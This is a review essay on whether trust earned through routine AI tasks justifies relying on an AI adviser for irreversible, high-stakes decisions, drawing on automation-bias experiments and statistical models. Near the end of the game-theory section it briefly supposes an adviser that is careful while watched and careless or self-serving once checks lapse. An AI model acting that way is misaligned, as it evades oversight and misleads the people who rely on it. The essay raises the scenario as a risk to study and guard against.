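# Does trust earned in routine AI use carry over to new, high-stakes advice?

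## What it means for trust in an AI adviser to carry over

People tend to check an automated aid less after using it for a long time without trouble. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have examined this tendency for decades, mostly in machines with one fixed job, such as autopilots and process-plant controllers. Carry-over is a separate effect, in which experience with an aid on one task changes how much a person trusts or relies on it for another. It matters more now that one AI system can do many jobs. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) expect people to use the same kind of assistant for research help, advice and long-term planning.

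In a hypothetical case, a government office uses an AI system for routine work, summarizing documents and drafting replies to letters, and officials find few mistakes over eight months. The government then has to decide whether to accept an international agreement that it cannot later leave. An official asks the same system, in the same window, and it recommends acceptance. Nobody in the office has seen it advise on anything similar. This raises a question of evidence, about how much the eight months should count in favour of the recommendation, and a question of psychology, about how much they will influence the officials. The two answers may be very different.

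### Trust, reliance, complacency and automation bias

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the observable act of following the agent's advice or handing it a task. Lee and See distinguish the two using a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only if circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time and a person's confidence in their own skill can all affect whether trust leads to reliance.

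In the office, one official may trust the system without relying on it. She thinks it would advise well on the agreement, but the law requires an opinion from the ministry's own lawyers, so she never asks it. A colleague with 300 letters to answer by Friday relies on the system without much trusting it. He thinks its drafts are mediocre and sends them anyway. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes this second pattern in a cross-cultural study, whose participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet revised their judgements by similar amounts on the advice of either.

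Complacency means checking an automated aid less than its real error rate warrants. How much checking is warranted also depends on how long a check takes and how long a missed mistake takes to repair. Suppose one summary in twenty contains a mistake and a check takes ten minutes. If a missed mistake takes an hour to repair, skipping the check adds three minutes of repair work on average, less than the check would take, so an official who skips it is behaving sensibly. If the repair takes ten hours, skipping the check adds thirty minutes on average, and the same habit is complacent. Lee and See cite a similar argument by the researcher Neville Moray, that operators who check a machine only occasionally may be balancing the effort of monitoring against the chance of failure.

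Automation bias is acting on an aid's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. Complacency makes it more likely, but either can occur without the other. An official who skips checks she should make is complacent, but if every summary she receives happens to be right, no automation bias follows. Another official checks a summary against the treaty text, sees that the withdrawal clause contradicts it, and follows the summary anyway. He shows automation bias without complacency, because he checked enough. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, also describe automation bias as deference to a system's output despite contradictory evidence.

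A trusting disposition is not the same as complacency. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a questionnaire to measure people's general tendency to trust automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high complacency scores caught 53.4% of its failures, while the others caught 18.7%. Trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, though Lee and See say this explanation needs more study.

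Researchers define trust differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, call it a willingness to be vulnerable, while Lee and See call it an attitude. Everett and colleagues find that researchers use the word for ratings of a system's ability, stated willingness to rely on it, and behaviour. They also report an objection from philosophers that trust in the full sense requires a trustee with motives and commitments, so people can only rely on a machine, not trust it. Everett and colleagues reply that people treat AI systems as things they can trust, whether or not the concept strictly fits, and that this is enough to make the attitude worth studying.

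### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe appropriate trust using three properties. To illustrate them, we can measure an official's trust by how many outputs in a hundred she expects to be right, although trust is an attitude and more than a percentage.

Calibration is the match between trust and capability. If the system gets 95 of every 100 summaries right and the official expects 95, her trust is calibrated. If she expects 99, she overtrusts it and will meet five errors when she prepared for one. If she expects 80, she distrusts it and will make needless checks. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) credits the idea to Muir, a human-factors researcher who wrote about it in 1987.

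Resolution is how finely trust separates levels of capability. Suppose the office tries three systems that get 95, 75 and 55 out of 100 summaries right, and an official expects 80, 75 and 70. She ranks them correctly, and her average of 75 is right, but her estimates span only 10 points while the actual scores span 40. She underestimates the best system by 15 points and overestimates the worst by the same amount.

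Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of a system or to a particular time. Functional specificity concerns the parts. Over the eight months, the office has received 900 summaries, of which 95% were right, and 100 draft replies, of which 75% were right. Overall, 930 of the 1,000 outputs were right, or 93%. An official who expects every kind of output to be right 93% of the time is well calibrated for the system as a whole, but her estimate for replies is 18 percentage points too high. If she also applies that figure to the agreement, she has no record to support it. Applying one overall level of trust to every task is called wholesale generalization, and it is the extreme case of carry-over.

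Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in a machine's capability over time. Suppose the supplier replaces the underlying model and accuracy on summaries falls from 95% to 80%. After 1,000 old summaries and 100 new ones, an official who averages over all of them will still expect about 94% to be right. Lee and See also use the term for the adjustments people should make when the situation changes and the machine's capability changes with it, so trust needs both temporal and functional specificity when the official asks about a treaty.

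Some early evidence suggests that operators can keep their trust specific to each part of a system. In experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower people's trust in similar controllers that worked independently. This evidence is only partly encouraging, because the experiments concerned how distrust spreads after a fault, and trust built over a long run of successes might spread differently. The operators also used distinct controllers, and Lee and See note that how specific trust is depends on the information operators see and on their goals. Office workers who type every request into one box have much less to remind them that summarizing and advising are different functions.

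### Predictability, dependability and faith

Muir also offered an account of how trust in a machine might come to extend beyond its record, adapted from work by Rempel, Holmes and Zanna on close relationships between people. Jieun Lee (2020) describes its three stages in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. The first is predictability, when the user sees that the machine acts consistently in a given situation. The second is dependability, when the user stops thinking about particular actions and judges that the machine as a whole is reliable. The last is faith, the expectation that the machine will perform in future situations that its past behaviour does not cover.

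In the office, predictability means knowing that the morning's summaries will be as good as yesterday's. Dependability means thinking "it's a good system". Asking the system about the agreement and acting on its answer requires what Muir calls faith.

Muir and Moray tested the sequence in 1996 with people who ran a simulated milk-pasteurization plant and filled in questionnaires about its automatic equipment. They found the reverse order, with ratings of faith best predicting overall trust at the start, then dependability, and finally predictability. Jieun Lee reran the experiment with twelve male students on a rebuilt version of the plant, then used the same scales in a driving simulator, and later in the plant again with engineering students. Dependability was generally the best predictor across the three studies, but in the last one faith was the best predictor when participants understood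 how all the parts of the plant worked.

Lee and See explain the reversal by rejecting the idea that trust develops in fixed stages. People can base trust on a machine's performance (what it has done), its process (how it works) or its purpose (what its designers built it for), and they use whichever information they have. Muir and Moray's operators had read a description of the automation's purpose before they saw it do anything. A label may be enough to create trust, since people in another study that Lee and See cite thought a television set presented as a specialist in news provided better content than a general-purpose one.

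The government office's officials may have believed from the start, because of the supplier's name or a newspaper article, that the system would advise well on treaties. If so, their later reliance on it did not come from eight months of good summaries and is not carry-over. The pasteurization studies cannot show whether such reliance comes from prior belief or from experience, because their participants rated faith on a questionnaire and never had to give the machine a different kind of job.

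The summaries are also limited evidence. Everett and colleagues distinguish performance trust, which concerns ability and reliability, from moral trust, which concerns whether a system is ethical and sincere. Accurate summaries bear on performance trust. But a recommendation about an irreversible agreement also depends on whose interests the system weighs and how heavily, and an official could learn little about that even from many accurate summaries.

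### The proposal to bootstrap trust

Governments make few irreversible decisions, and the results can take decades to appear, so no adviser, human or machine, can build a long record on them. Small decisions are common, and their results appear quickly. Bootstrapping trust means letting an adviser earn it on low-stakes decisions and then extending it to higher-stakes ones. The office might go from summaries to advice on minor meetings, then to advice on agreements that the government can cancel, and only then to advice on the one it cannot cancel.

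Lee and See argue that people usually have to rely on automation before their trust in it can grow, because relying on it is how they see it work. This is a reason to start small. But they also warn that people monitor highly trusted automation less, so trust can keep growing even when faults occur. Suppose the office receives 200 summaries a month, ten of them wrong. In the first month, the officials check all 200 and find ten mistakes. By the eighth month, they check 20 and find one. The system has not improved, but an official who remembers only the number of mistakes found will think it has.

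Whether bootstrapping could work safely depends on three empirical questions: does reliance grow with long uneventful use, does that growth carry over to other tasks, and do high stakes interrupt it? If reliance does not grow, there is no added reliance to carry over. If it grows but stays with the summaries, the office does not come to rely on the AI for everything, but it also gains no help with the agreement. Bootstrapping is dangerous if the growth spreads to every task and does not slow when the potential loss is large.

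It is not obvious whether higher stakes should make people rely on an AI adviser more or less. In Lee and See's model, perceived risk affects whether trust leads to an intention to rely, so an official could trust the system as much as before and still decline to follow its advice on a treaty. Everett and colleagues likewise suggest that people who say they trust an AI system may not use it when they see high risk. But Pearson and colleagues (2016) cite an experiment by Lyons and Stokes in which people relied more on automation in the riskier scenarios. That experiment did not measure trust, and Pearson and colleagues doubt whether its human adviser gave consistent recommendations. Any inconsistency may have led people to rely more on the automation.

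### Novelty, difficulty and stakes

The request about the agreement differs from the office's daily work in three ways. It is novel, because the office has never tested the system on such a question. It is difficult, because even a capable adviser could easily get it wrong. And the stakes, meaning the size of the loss if the advice is wrong, are very high. Any of these can change while the others stay the same.

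| Request to the system | Novel? | Difficult? | High stakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize a short memo for the office bulletin | No | No | No |
| Suggest a name for the bulletin | Yes | No | No |
| Summarize a 400-page engineering report for the archive | No | Yes | No |
| Summarize a one-page evacuation order for rescue crews | No | No | Yes |
| Advise on the irreversible agreement | Yes | Yes | Yes |

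Many studies change two or three of these factors together, and the effects may then cancel out. Lee and See report that operators with little confidence in their own ability rely more on automatic control, so a hard question may increase reliance by making people doubt themselves. High stakes may reduce reliance by making people cautious. If an experimenter moves people from easy, low-stakes questions to hard, high-stakes ones and sees no change in reliance, the experimenter cannot tell whether difficulty and stakes had no effect or had opposite effects that cancelled out.

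To measure carry-over, an experimenter has to compare people with different histories on the same new task. Half the participants might use an AI system that gives them accurate summaries for weeks, while the other half don't use it. Both groups would then receive the same advice from the system on an agreement. If 70% of the experienced group and 55% of the newcomers follow it, carry-over is 15 percentage points. Following good advice more often is a gain, but some of the advice has to be wrong to test whether the experienced group also follows bad advice more often, which is automation bias.

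Few studies come close to this design, so the evidence has to come from several kinds of research. Researchers can use formal models to work out how much carry-over a given record would justify, but not how people behave. Long laboratory sessions can test whether reliance grows. Experiments that switch the task can isolate the effect of novelty, and those that vary only the potential loss can isolate the effect of stakes, but losses in a laboratory are usually small. Trials with physicians or officials come closer to real decisions and can test whether expertise protects people. Accident reports and usage logs cover real losses and long periods of use, but those users' histories were not randomly assigned, so the people who rely on a system most after a year may be the ones who trusted it most on the first day.

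## Models of how far a record on one task should count on another

Some carry-over is rational. A system that summarizes treaties accurately can evidently follow legal language, which advising on treaties also requires. Eight months of good summaries are therefore some evidence that the system will advise well, but weaker evidence than eight months of good treaty advice. How much the record should count depends on how closely ability on one task correlates with ability on the other. A small statistical model makes this relationship exact.

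### Abilities with a common part

We can measure a system's ability on a task in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. An ability of 1 means 2.7 right answers for every wrong one, or 73% accuracy. An ability of 4 means 55 right answers for every wrong one, or 98%. The scale has no upper limit, so moving from 98% to 99.9% counts as a large improvement, as it should when mistakes do serious harm.

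In one model, ability on any task is the sum of a general part, which is the same for every task, and a part specific to that task. Both parts vary across AI systems, independently of each other. The correlation r between ability on two different tasks is then the share of the variance that comes from the general part. If r is 0, a record on one task carries no information about any other. If r is 1, a single score describes the system completely, and it would be correct to generalize fully from one task to all others.

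Let task A be summarizing and task B be advising on agreements. Before seeing any record, an official expects an ability of 1 on each task, with a variance of 1. After a very long record on A she knows the system's ability on it almost exactly. If abilities follow a normal distribution, two formulas give her new beliefs about B:

- expected ability on B = prior mean + r × (ability on A − prior mean)
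- variance left on B = (1 − r²) × prior variance

If the ability on A is 4 and r is 0.3, the expected ability on B is 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.9, which corresponds to a median accuracy of 87%. If r is 0.9, the expected ability on B is 3.7 and the median accuracy is 98%.

| r | Median accuracy on B | Range with 95% probability | Share of prior variance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 28% to 95% | 100% |
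| 0.3 | 87% | 51% to 98% | 91% |
| 0.6 | 94% | 77% to 99% | 64% |
| 0.9 | 98% | 95% to 99% | 19% |

An official who assumes 0.9 when the true value is 0.3 expects about 2.4 errors per hundred pieces of advice, when the median is 13. She is also far too confident in that estimate. She sees only a 2.5% chance that accuracy on B is below 94.5%, when the real chance is about 84%.

A longer record on A barely reduces the uncertainty about B. If r is 0.3, about 91.5% of the prior variance on B is left after 900 summaries, 98% of them right, and 91% after a million. The remaining uncertainty is about the part of ability that is specific to advising, which summaries don't measure.

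An office learns more about whether a system can be trusted with something new from a few hundred outputs on each of ten tasks than from thousands on one. If the system reached 98% on ten different tasks, each with a correlation of 0.3 to the others and to B, the median accuracy on B would be 97% instead of 87%, because the ten scores together measure the general part much better. Even then, about three quarters of the prior variance would remain.

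In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) reach a similar result by another method. They ask how confident an assessor can be about a self-driving car's performance in summer after it has driven through a winter without failing. They consider every prior distribution consistent with a few stated beliefs, rather than choosing one, and report the lowest confidence that any of them yields. In their example, the assessor is 80% sure that the car fails in at most one driving scenario in 10,000 in each season, and 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. Another 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raise this to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would, and the confidence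 then levels off.

Even this exchange rate depends on the belief that summer is probably no worse, which the assessor can support with figures on how often bad conditions occur in each season. An official has no comparable grounds for thinking that advising on an irreversible agreement is no harder for an AI than summarizing one.

### Estimates of r for AI systems

Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models, give a rough idea of r. In *benchmark correlations*, the research institute Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between two benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, finds a mean correlation of 0.79 across twelve benchmarks on a leaderboard captured in July 2026. Tests that imitate paid professional work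 correlate with academic tests almost as strongly as with one another.

These figures probably overstate the r that an official needs. Newer models do better on nearly everything, so a comparison of models released years apart will show high correlations whatever the tasks are, as Epoch AI points out. The official already knows how new her system is, and her prior mean should reflect that, so she needs the correlation among systems of about the same age.

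Two of three attempts to remove the trend give lower numbers and the third gives mixed ones, but none is precise. When Zhu adjusts the scores for release date, the share of common variance carried by the largest factor falls from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the margin of error is wide enough that there may have been no fall. Zhu also reports a study by Kearns in which the mean correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that a model's scale predicts. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) computes correlations within successive generations of models and finds a mean of 0.90 for those released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 0.43 for those released from September 2024 onwards, a figure based on only four models.

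In the formula above, a correlation of 0.73 gives a median accuracy on B of 96%, while 0.48 gives 92%, which is twice as many errors. These figures are rough because benchmark correlations are not correlations between log-odds.

It is also unclear whether any of these correlations would hold for an unusual task. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two possible reasons why one number summarizes benchmark scores so well. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

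In the deep world, an AI's good summaries are evidence that it will also give an official good advice on an unusual question about a treaty. In the contingent world, they are evidence only if the developer also worked on treaty advice, which is unlikely if few customers ask for it and nobody can grade the answers. Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent world in Anthropic's Claude models, which were strong at multi-step computer tasks but not exceptional at advanced mathematics. It suggests testing models on something unusual to see whether their scores still follow general capability, but adds that outsiders can't tell what counts as unusual because they don't know what the models saw in training.

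### How people might judge which tasks are alike

Officials have a sense of which tasks resemble each other, rather than a calculated value of r. *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2019) presents mathematical models of how such a sense might shape trust in a robot. Each model treats trust as a function that gives every task its own value between 0 and 1.

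The first is a Bayesian model that uses a Gaussian process. The user has a hidden score for the robot on every task, and the scores for any set of tasks have a joint normal distribution. Each task is a point in what Soh and colleagues call a psychological task space, and scores for tasks that are closer together are more strongly correlated. When the robot succeeds at a task, the user applies Bayes' rule, which raises the score for that task and, by smaller amounts, the scores for nearby tasks. This correlation plays the same role as r, but it exists in the user's mind. If it is higher than the real correlation between the robot's abilities, the user will carry over too much trust.

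In the basic Bayesian model, success at an easy task raises trust in a hard one as much as success at the hard task raises trust in the easy one. Soh and colleagues found in an experiment that people carry trust over more readily to easier tasks, so the researchers added prior beliefs about difficulty to the model. In the version that worked best, the user's prior beliefs take the form of a few imaginary past successes and failures, which real observations then have to outweigh.

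People may not follow Bayes' rule, so Soh and colleagues also trained a neural network that does not use it. The network compresses everything the user has seen the robot do into a list of numbers, and combines this list with another that describes the new task. Training determines how each success or failure changes the first list. This makes the network flexible, but its updates are hard to interpret. A third model combines the other two by adding a learned correction to the Bayesian update. The correction was sometimes large when the Bayesian update was close to zero, so they conclude that trust is not purely Bayesian.

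In tests, the models predicted people's trust in tasks left out of the training data. On the scale from 0 to 1, the combined model was off by an average of 0.156 for a household robot and 0.163 for a simulated self-driving car. A model with a single level of trust for all tasks was off by 0.195 and 0.222. This suggests that those users did not extend the same trust to every task, but they had watched only two demonstrations each. Someone who has used a system for months might distinguish less carefully between its tasks. The models also cover only trust in a robot's abilities, not its intentions.

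The task space can misrepresent how similar tasks are. Soh and colleagues placed tasks in it by the wording of their descriptions. After a robot had steered around obstacles but failed to pick up a lemon, one of their models predicted that a user's trust in the robot to "navigate to the moon" would be 0.83, because the description resembled those of the other navigation tasks. An official who judges similarity by the wording of requests could make a similar mistake, since "summarize this treaty" and "assess this treaty" differ by one word but are different tasks.

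### Stakes and the length of a record

Raising the stakes changes how accurate the system has to be on B, but not how accurate it is likely to be. Suppose that right advice on the agreement gains the government one unit of value, wrong advice loses it 999, and declining the agreement neither gains nor loses anything. If the advice is wrong with probability e, following it gains (1 − e) − 999e on average, which is positive only if e is below 0.1%.

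Even with r at 0.9, the example system's median error rate on B is 2.4%, which is 24 times the required 0.1%. To bring the median down to 0.1%, the system would have to make no more than one error in about 1,900 summaries. With r at 0.3, it could make no more than one in about a billion. The second figure isn't a reliable estimate, because it assumes the normal distribution holds at extremes that nobody has observed. But it does show that when the correlation is weak, a good record on one task provides little support for a decision with very high stakes.

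A record on B itself would be better evidence, but it would have to be long. If n independent cases contain no errors, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n (the rule of three). The rule works because a system with an error rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a mistake. The office would therefore need about 3,000 error-free cases to show that the advice is accurate enough, or about 4,700 cases if one contained an error. An official who cares only about the average outcome would need only about 1,000 error-free cases, if she started by treating every possible error rate as equally likely.

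The independence of the cases in a record matters as much as their number. If 3,000 draft replies all use the same template, the system may succeed or fail on all of them for the same reason, so they are closer to one test than to 3,000. Irreversible agreements have the opposite problem, because a government sees few of them and those few differ greatly.

The 0.1% threshold also assumes that the government can reject the advice without harm. High stakes justify demanding near-perfect advice only when there is a safe alternative to following it. If the government must choose between two irreversible options, and its officials would choose wrongly 3% of the time on their own, advice that is wrong 2% of the time would be an improvement, however high the stakes.

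Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose introducing a new type of system gradually, keeping the risk of accidents acceptable at each stage and using its safe operation to justify the next expansion. This is close to bootstrapping trust, except that an office that moves from letters to agreements changes the task, whereas a larger fleet of self-driving cars mostly does more of the same driving. At each step, the office therefore needs new evidence on the new task or a good reason to believe that r is high.

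### Mistakes that nobody sees

The discussion so far has assumed that the user knows which answers were wrong. Soh and colleagues make the same assumption in their models, and they leave open how people judge a robot whose failures they don't always observe. Users of an AI adviser usually don't see all of its failures, because a wrong summary looks much like a right one until somebody compares it with the original.

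Use can seem uneventful even when a system makes mistakes, because the user doesn't check every output. If 5% of a system's outputs contain mistakes and a user checks one output in five at random, she will see mistakes in only about 1% of all outputs. She can still estimate the error rate correctly, at about 5%, if she divides the mistakes she finds by the number of outputs she checked. If she divides by all the outputs she received, she will think the system is 99% accurate when it is 95% accurate.

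This error compounds any mistake about r. A user who believes the AI is 99% accurate on A and the correlation is 0.9 expects advice on B to be wrong 1.4% of the time. If the accuracy is really 95% and the correlation is 0.3, the median error rate on B is 17%, about twelve times as high.

A feedback loop can produce this situation even if the user starts out checking everything. The officials who went from checking all 200 of a month's summaries to checking 20 could have done so gradually, by basing how much they checked each month on how many mistakes they had found the month before. After finding ten mistakes in the first month, they check 72% of the next month's summaries and find about seven, so they check 52% the month after and find about five. By the eighth month they are checking 10% and finding one. Each reduction is a sensible response to an apparent improvement, but the officials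 are finding fewer mistakes only because they are checking fewer summaries.

The loop also hides deterioration. If an update doubled the error rate to 10% in the eighth month, the officials would find about two mistakes in the 20 summaries they checked. That is more than they had come to expect, but still fewer than the ten or so they found in the first month, when the error rate was 5%.

Dividing by the number of checks breaks the loop but does not restore the lost evidence. With 20 checks a month and a true error rate of 5%, the officials would find no mistakes in about one month out of three. Also, only checked outputs count towards the rule of three, so if the office checks one output in five, it needs 15,000 outputs to get 3,000 verified cases, which would take more than six years.

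### A game between users and developers

In the office, the error rate stays the same however much the officials check. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) study what happens when developers respond to how closely users are watching. They define trust as checking less often, which an observer can measure and which is closer to reliance than to the attitude that Lee and See describe.

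In this model, a user and a developer interact for ten rounds. The developer offers either a safe product, which costs more to make, or an unsafe one, which risks a fine. The simplest users always adopt the product or never do. Others check it every round and stop using it if it proves unsafe. A more trusting type starts the same way, but checks only one round in four after three safe rounds in a row. If it catches unsafe behaviour, it goes back to checking every round. With a safe developer, this user pays for 4.75 checks on average over the ten rounds, instead of ten. A distrustful type instead gives up on the product after three unsafe rounds and then checks it only occasionally. Users and developers then tend to copy whichever strategies earn more in their own group.

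Bashir and colleagues find three stable outcomes: users avoid unsafe products, adopt unsafe products, or adopt safe ones. Adoption of safe products is stable when the fine for an unsafe product exceeds the extra cost of making it safe. Widespread use of unsafe products is stable when the fine is too small and the products still give users some benefit. This is worrying because an AI system that is unsafe in rare cases could still be useful every day.

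When the fine alone is too small to deter developers, the outcome depends on the cost of checking. At a low cost, enough users keep checking that developers keep their products safe. At a moderate cost, behaviour cycles: users stop checking because products are safe, developers cut corners because nobody checks, and users start checking again. At a high cost, most users at first adopt without checking, developers take advantage of this, and adoption collapses. Simulations in which users and developers learn from their own experience were more stable, because some users kept checking occasionally, which was enough to deter developers.

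These results strengthen the case for continuing to check even when checks find no errors, since the checking itself may be preventing them. A single office has little influence over its supplier, but its decision to stop checking adds to the effect of other offices doing the same. This conclusion applies more to safety that developers can choose to pay for than to errors that no developer yet knows how to prevent.

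The model doesn't include carry-over between tasks, because each developer offers one product for one purpose. Each developer is also either safe in all ten rounds or unsafe in all ten, so none behaves well for three rounds and then cuts corners once users start checking less. That strategy would be the most dangerous one for bootstrapping trust, because an adviser that was careful with small decisions and careless or self-serving with large ones would pass every check the office made before asking about the agreement.

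## Experiments on reliance after long trouble-free use

The officials who went from checking 200 summaries a month to checking 20 are an invented example. To test whether real people check less over time, psychologists have given them an aid that works well for a while, then let it fail and recorded whether anybody noticed. Most of these experiments lasted hours rather than months. They differ in whether the researchers measured trust, reliance or checking.

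### Watching an automated task while doing others

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran the best-known experiment of this kind. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe apparently the same one in more detail. Twenty-four adults did three jobs at once on a simple flight simulator. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks to keep two at a set level, and supervised software that monitored four gauges. In every ten-minute block, 16 malfunctions pushed a gauge's pointer off centre. The software corrected most of them. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

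For twelve participants, the software's reliability stayed constant. In every ten-minute block, it caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) for six of them and 9 of the 16 (56.25%) for the other six. For the remaining twelve participants, reliability alternated between these two levels from one block to the next. Everyone completed twelve blocks over four sessions, two hours in all, and the researchers switched the software off for the last two blocks.

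In the first block, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the software's failures they caught. After the fourth block, the variable group was catching more than 80%, while the constant group stayed at a low level. When the software stopped working altogether, the constant group improved but did not reach the variable group's level. In the 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, where reliability was also constant, even the more successful participants caught only about half of the failures.

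Average reliability was the same for both groups, so its consistency seems to have made the difference. Parasuraman and colleagues explain this with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a view of a device when they first encounter it, and that the view becomes more fixed each time they encounter the device in the same form. The view doesn't settle if the software's performance keeps changing. An AI system that makes the same small share of mistakes every month is more like the constant condition.

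Neither group's use was free of trouble, because even the better software missed two malfunctions every ten minutes. But the simulator gave feedback only for correct responses, and an unnoticed malfunction ended by itself after ten seconds. People who missed more failures therefore had less reason to think anything was wrong.

Real equipment may fail only once in a long period. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) tested this by having the automation miss a single malfunction, either early or late in a half-hour session. When participants had other tasks to do, fewer of them caught the late failure than the early one. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) tested systems far more reliable than those in the 1993 experiment. Participants caught fewer failures as reliability rose, and did worst on the most demanding displays. Those who trusted the system more tended to monitor it less well.

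The 1993 experiment found no significant difference between 56.25% and 87.5% reliability, which seems to conflict with Bailey and Scerbo's result. Six people per level may have been too few to detect a difference. Alternatively, reliability may matter mainly when it is very high and failures are so rare that people stop expecting them. In that case, a more accurate adviser would make fewer mistakes, but users would be less likely to catch each one.

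The effect seems to require competing work. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people whose only task was watching the gauges detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. An official who spends a week examining one recommendation on a treaty may therefore be more careful than when working through 300 letters. But a flaw in the treaty advice may be harder to recognize than a pointer drifting off centre, which is easy to spot for anyone who looks.

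The effect of personality is less certain. In the experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught more failures. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) reviews a later study that found the opposite. Prinzel and colleagues (2001) gave 40 students two 40-minute sessions on similar tasks, and those with high scores did worse at monitoring and tracking. The scores also correlated strongly with proneness to boredom (0.60) and everyday lapses of attention (0.71), so the questionnaire may partly measure how easily people's minds wander.

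### Checking a diagnosis before acting on it

Detection rates measure checking only indirectly, because a person who misses a failure may have looked at the gauge at the wrong moment. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) measured checking directly, using a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a revised version. When a component breaks, an alarm comes on and an aid names the fault, such as a leaking valve. The participant can order the repair at once or check the diagnosis first, which for most faults means opening two to four readings. Each reading stays hidden until the participant clicks on it, and disappears after ten seconds. The researchers can therefore compare the readings a participant opened with the ones needed to verify the diagnosis.

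In two experiments, a diagnostic aid gave a wrong diagnosis after a series of correct ones. In Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's experiment, 21% of participants followed it. In Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, 18 of 24 participants (75%) did. Most of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had generally not been checking the aid's diagnoses properly. Participants who had never seen the aid fail during practice checked less thoroughly than those who had.

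A minority of those who made the error had opened every reading they needed to check the aid. According to Manzey and colleagues, people may see the contradiction and decide to believe the aid anyway, or they may look at the reading without taking it in. If the second case is common, a log showing that officials opened the treaty text before approving a summary would overstate how much they had checked.

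Manzey and colleagues also tested whether automation bias depends on how much an aid does. They gave 56 engineering students either no aid or one of three. The simplest gave only a diagnosis, another also listed actions to take, and the most advanced carried out the actions once the participant agreed. Automation bias appeared with all three and was no stronger with the more automated ones. This suggests that restricting an AI system to giving advice isn't enough to prevent automation bias.

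Bahner and colleagues let some participants experience missed alarms during training and only told the others that failures might occur. Those who had experienced misses supervised the alarm more closely and overlooked fewer faults. But they did not check the aid's diagnoses any more carefully, and they followed wrong ones just as often. They became more cautious only about the function that had failed, even though the same aid performed both. This functional specificity was harmful here because the missed alarms were a warning about the whole aid.

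Wrong advice after a run of correct advice may also be worse than no advice. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, gave people several trials with a flawless aid, then either a wrong recommendation or none. The wrong recommendation reduced accuracy more; users who get no recommendation at least know they have to work out the answer themselves.

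### How attention shifts and why nothing corrects it

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) review these experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and argue that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both.

1. A reliable and consistent aid makes a person more willing to leave it alone. How willing also depends on the person's attitude to technology.
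2. This willingness has little effect until something else needs attention. Under a heavy load of other tasks, the person gives the automated task less.
3. The person then checks less often or less completely, or looks at information without processing it.
4. Usually the aid is right and nothing bad happens. The person has saved effort at no visible cost, which makes them more willing to leave the aid alone next time.
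5. When the aid fails, the person may miss the problem or follow wrong advice. If they find out, their trust falls and they check more.

The fourth step is feedback from uneventful experience. It resembles the checking loop in the government office, but nobody has to estimate an error rate or decide to check less. Saving effort is rewarding in itself, and people get that reward every time the aid is right. The fifth step can reverse the process only if someone discovers the failure. In the flight simulator, a participant who missed a malfunction saw nothing afterwards that would have prompted this correction.

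Participants in the life-support simulation soon found out if they had followed a bad diagnosis, because a wrong repair left the warning light red. Manzey and colleagues used the simulation to study how automation bias develops with experience, and found that failures had stronger effects than a run of reliable performance. One discovered mistake might undo the effect of many successes. But an office can't count on this protection if its adviser's mistakes take years to appear.

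Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that experts as well as novices become complacent, that simple practice doesn't remove this complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. This fits the finding that warning people about possible failures had less effect than letting them experience failures. Practice with a mostly reliable aid adds to the uneventful experience that, in this account, makes people check less.

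### When checking less is the right decision

Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected that missing a failure does not prove complacency. A person with several things to watch cannot look at all of them at once, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. Moray and Inagaki argued that to prove complacency, researchers must work out how often an ideal observer would check and show that people check less often.

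The ideal rate of checking depends on how long a check takes and how long a missed mistake takes to repair, as it did with the office's summaries. If checks catch every mistake, checking saves time on average when the chance of a mistake is greater than the checking time divided by the repair time. For a ten-minute check and a ten-hour repair, that threshold is 1/60.

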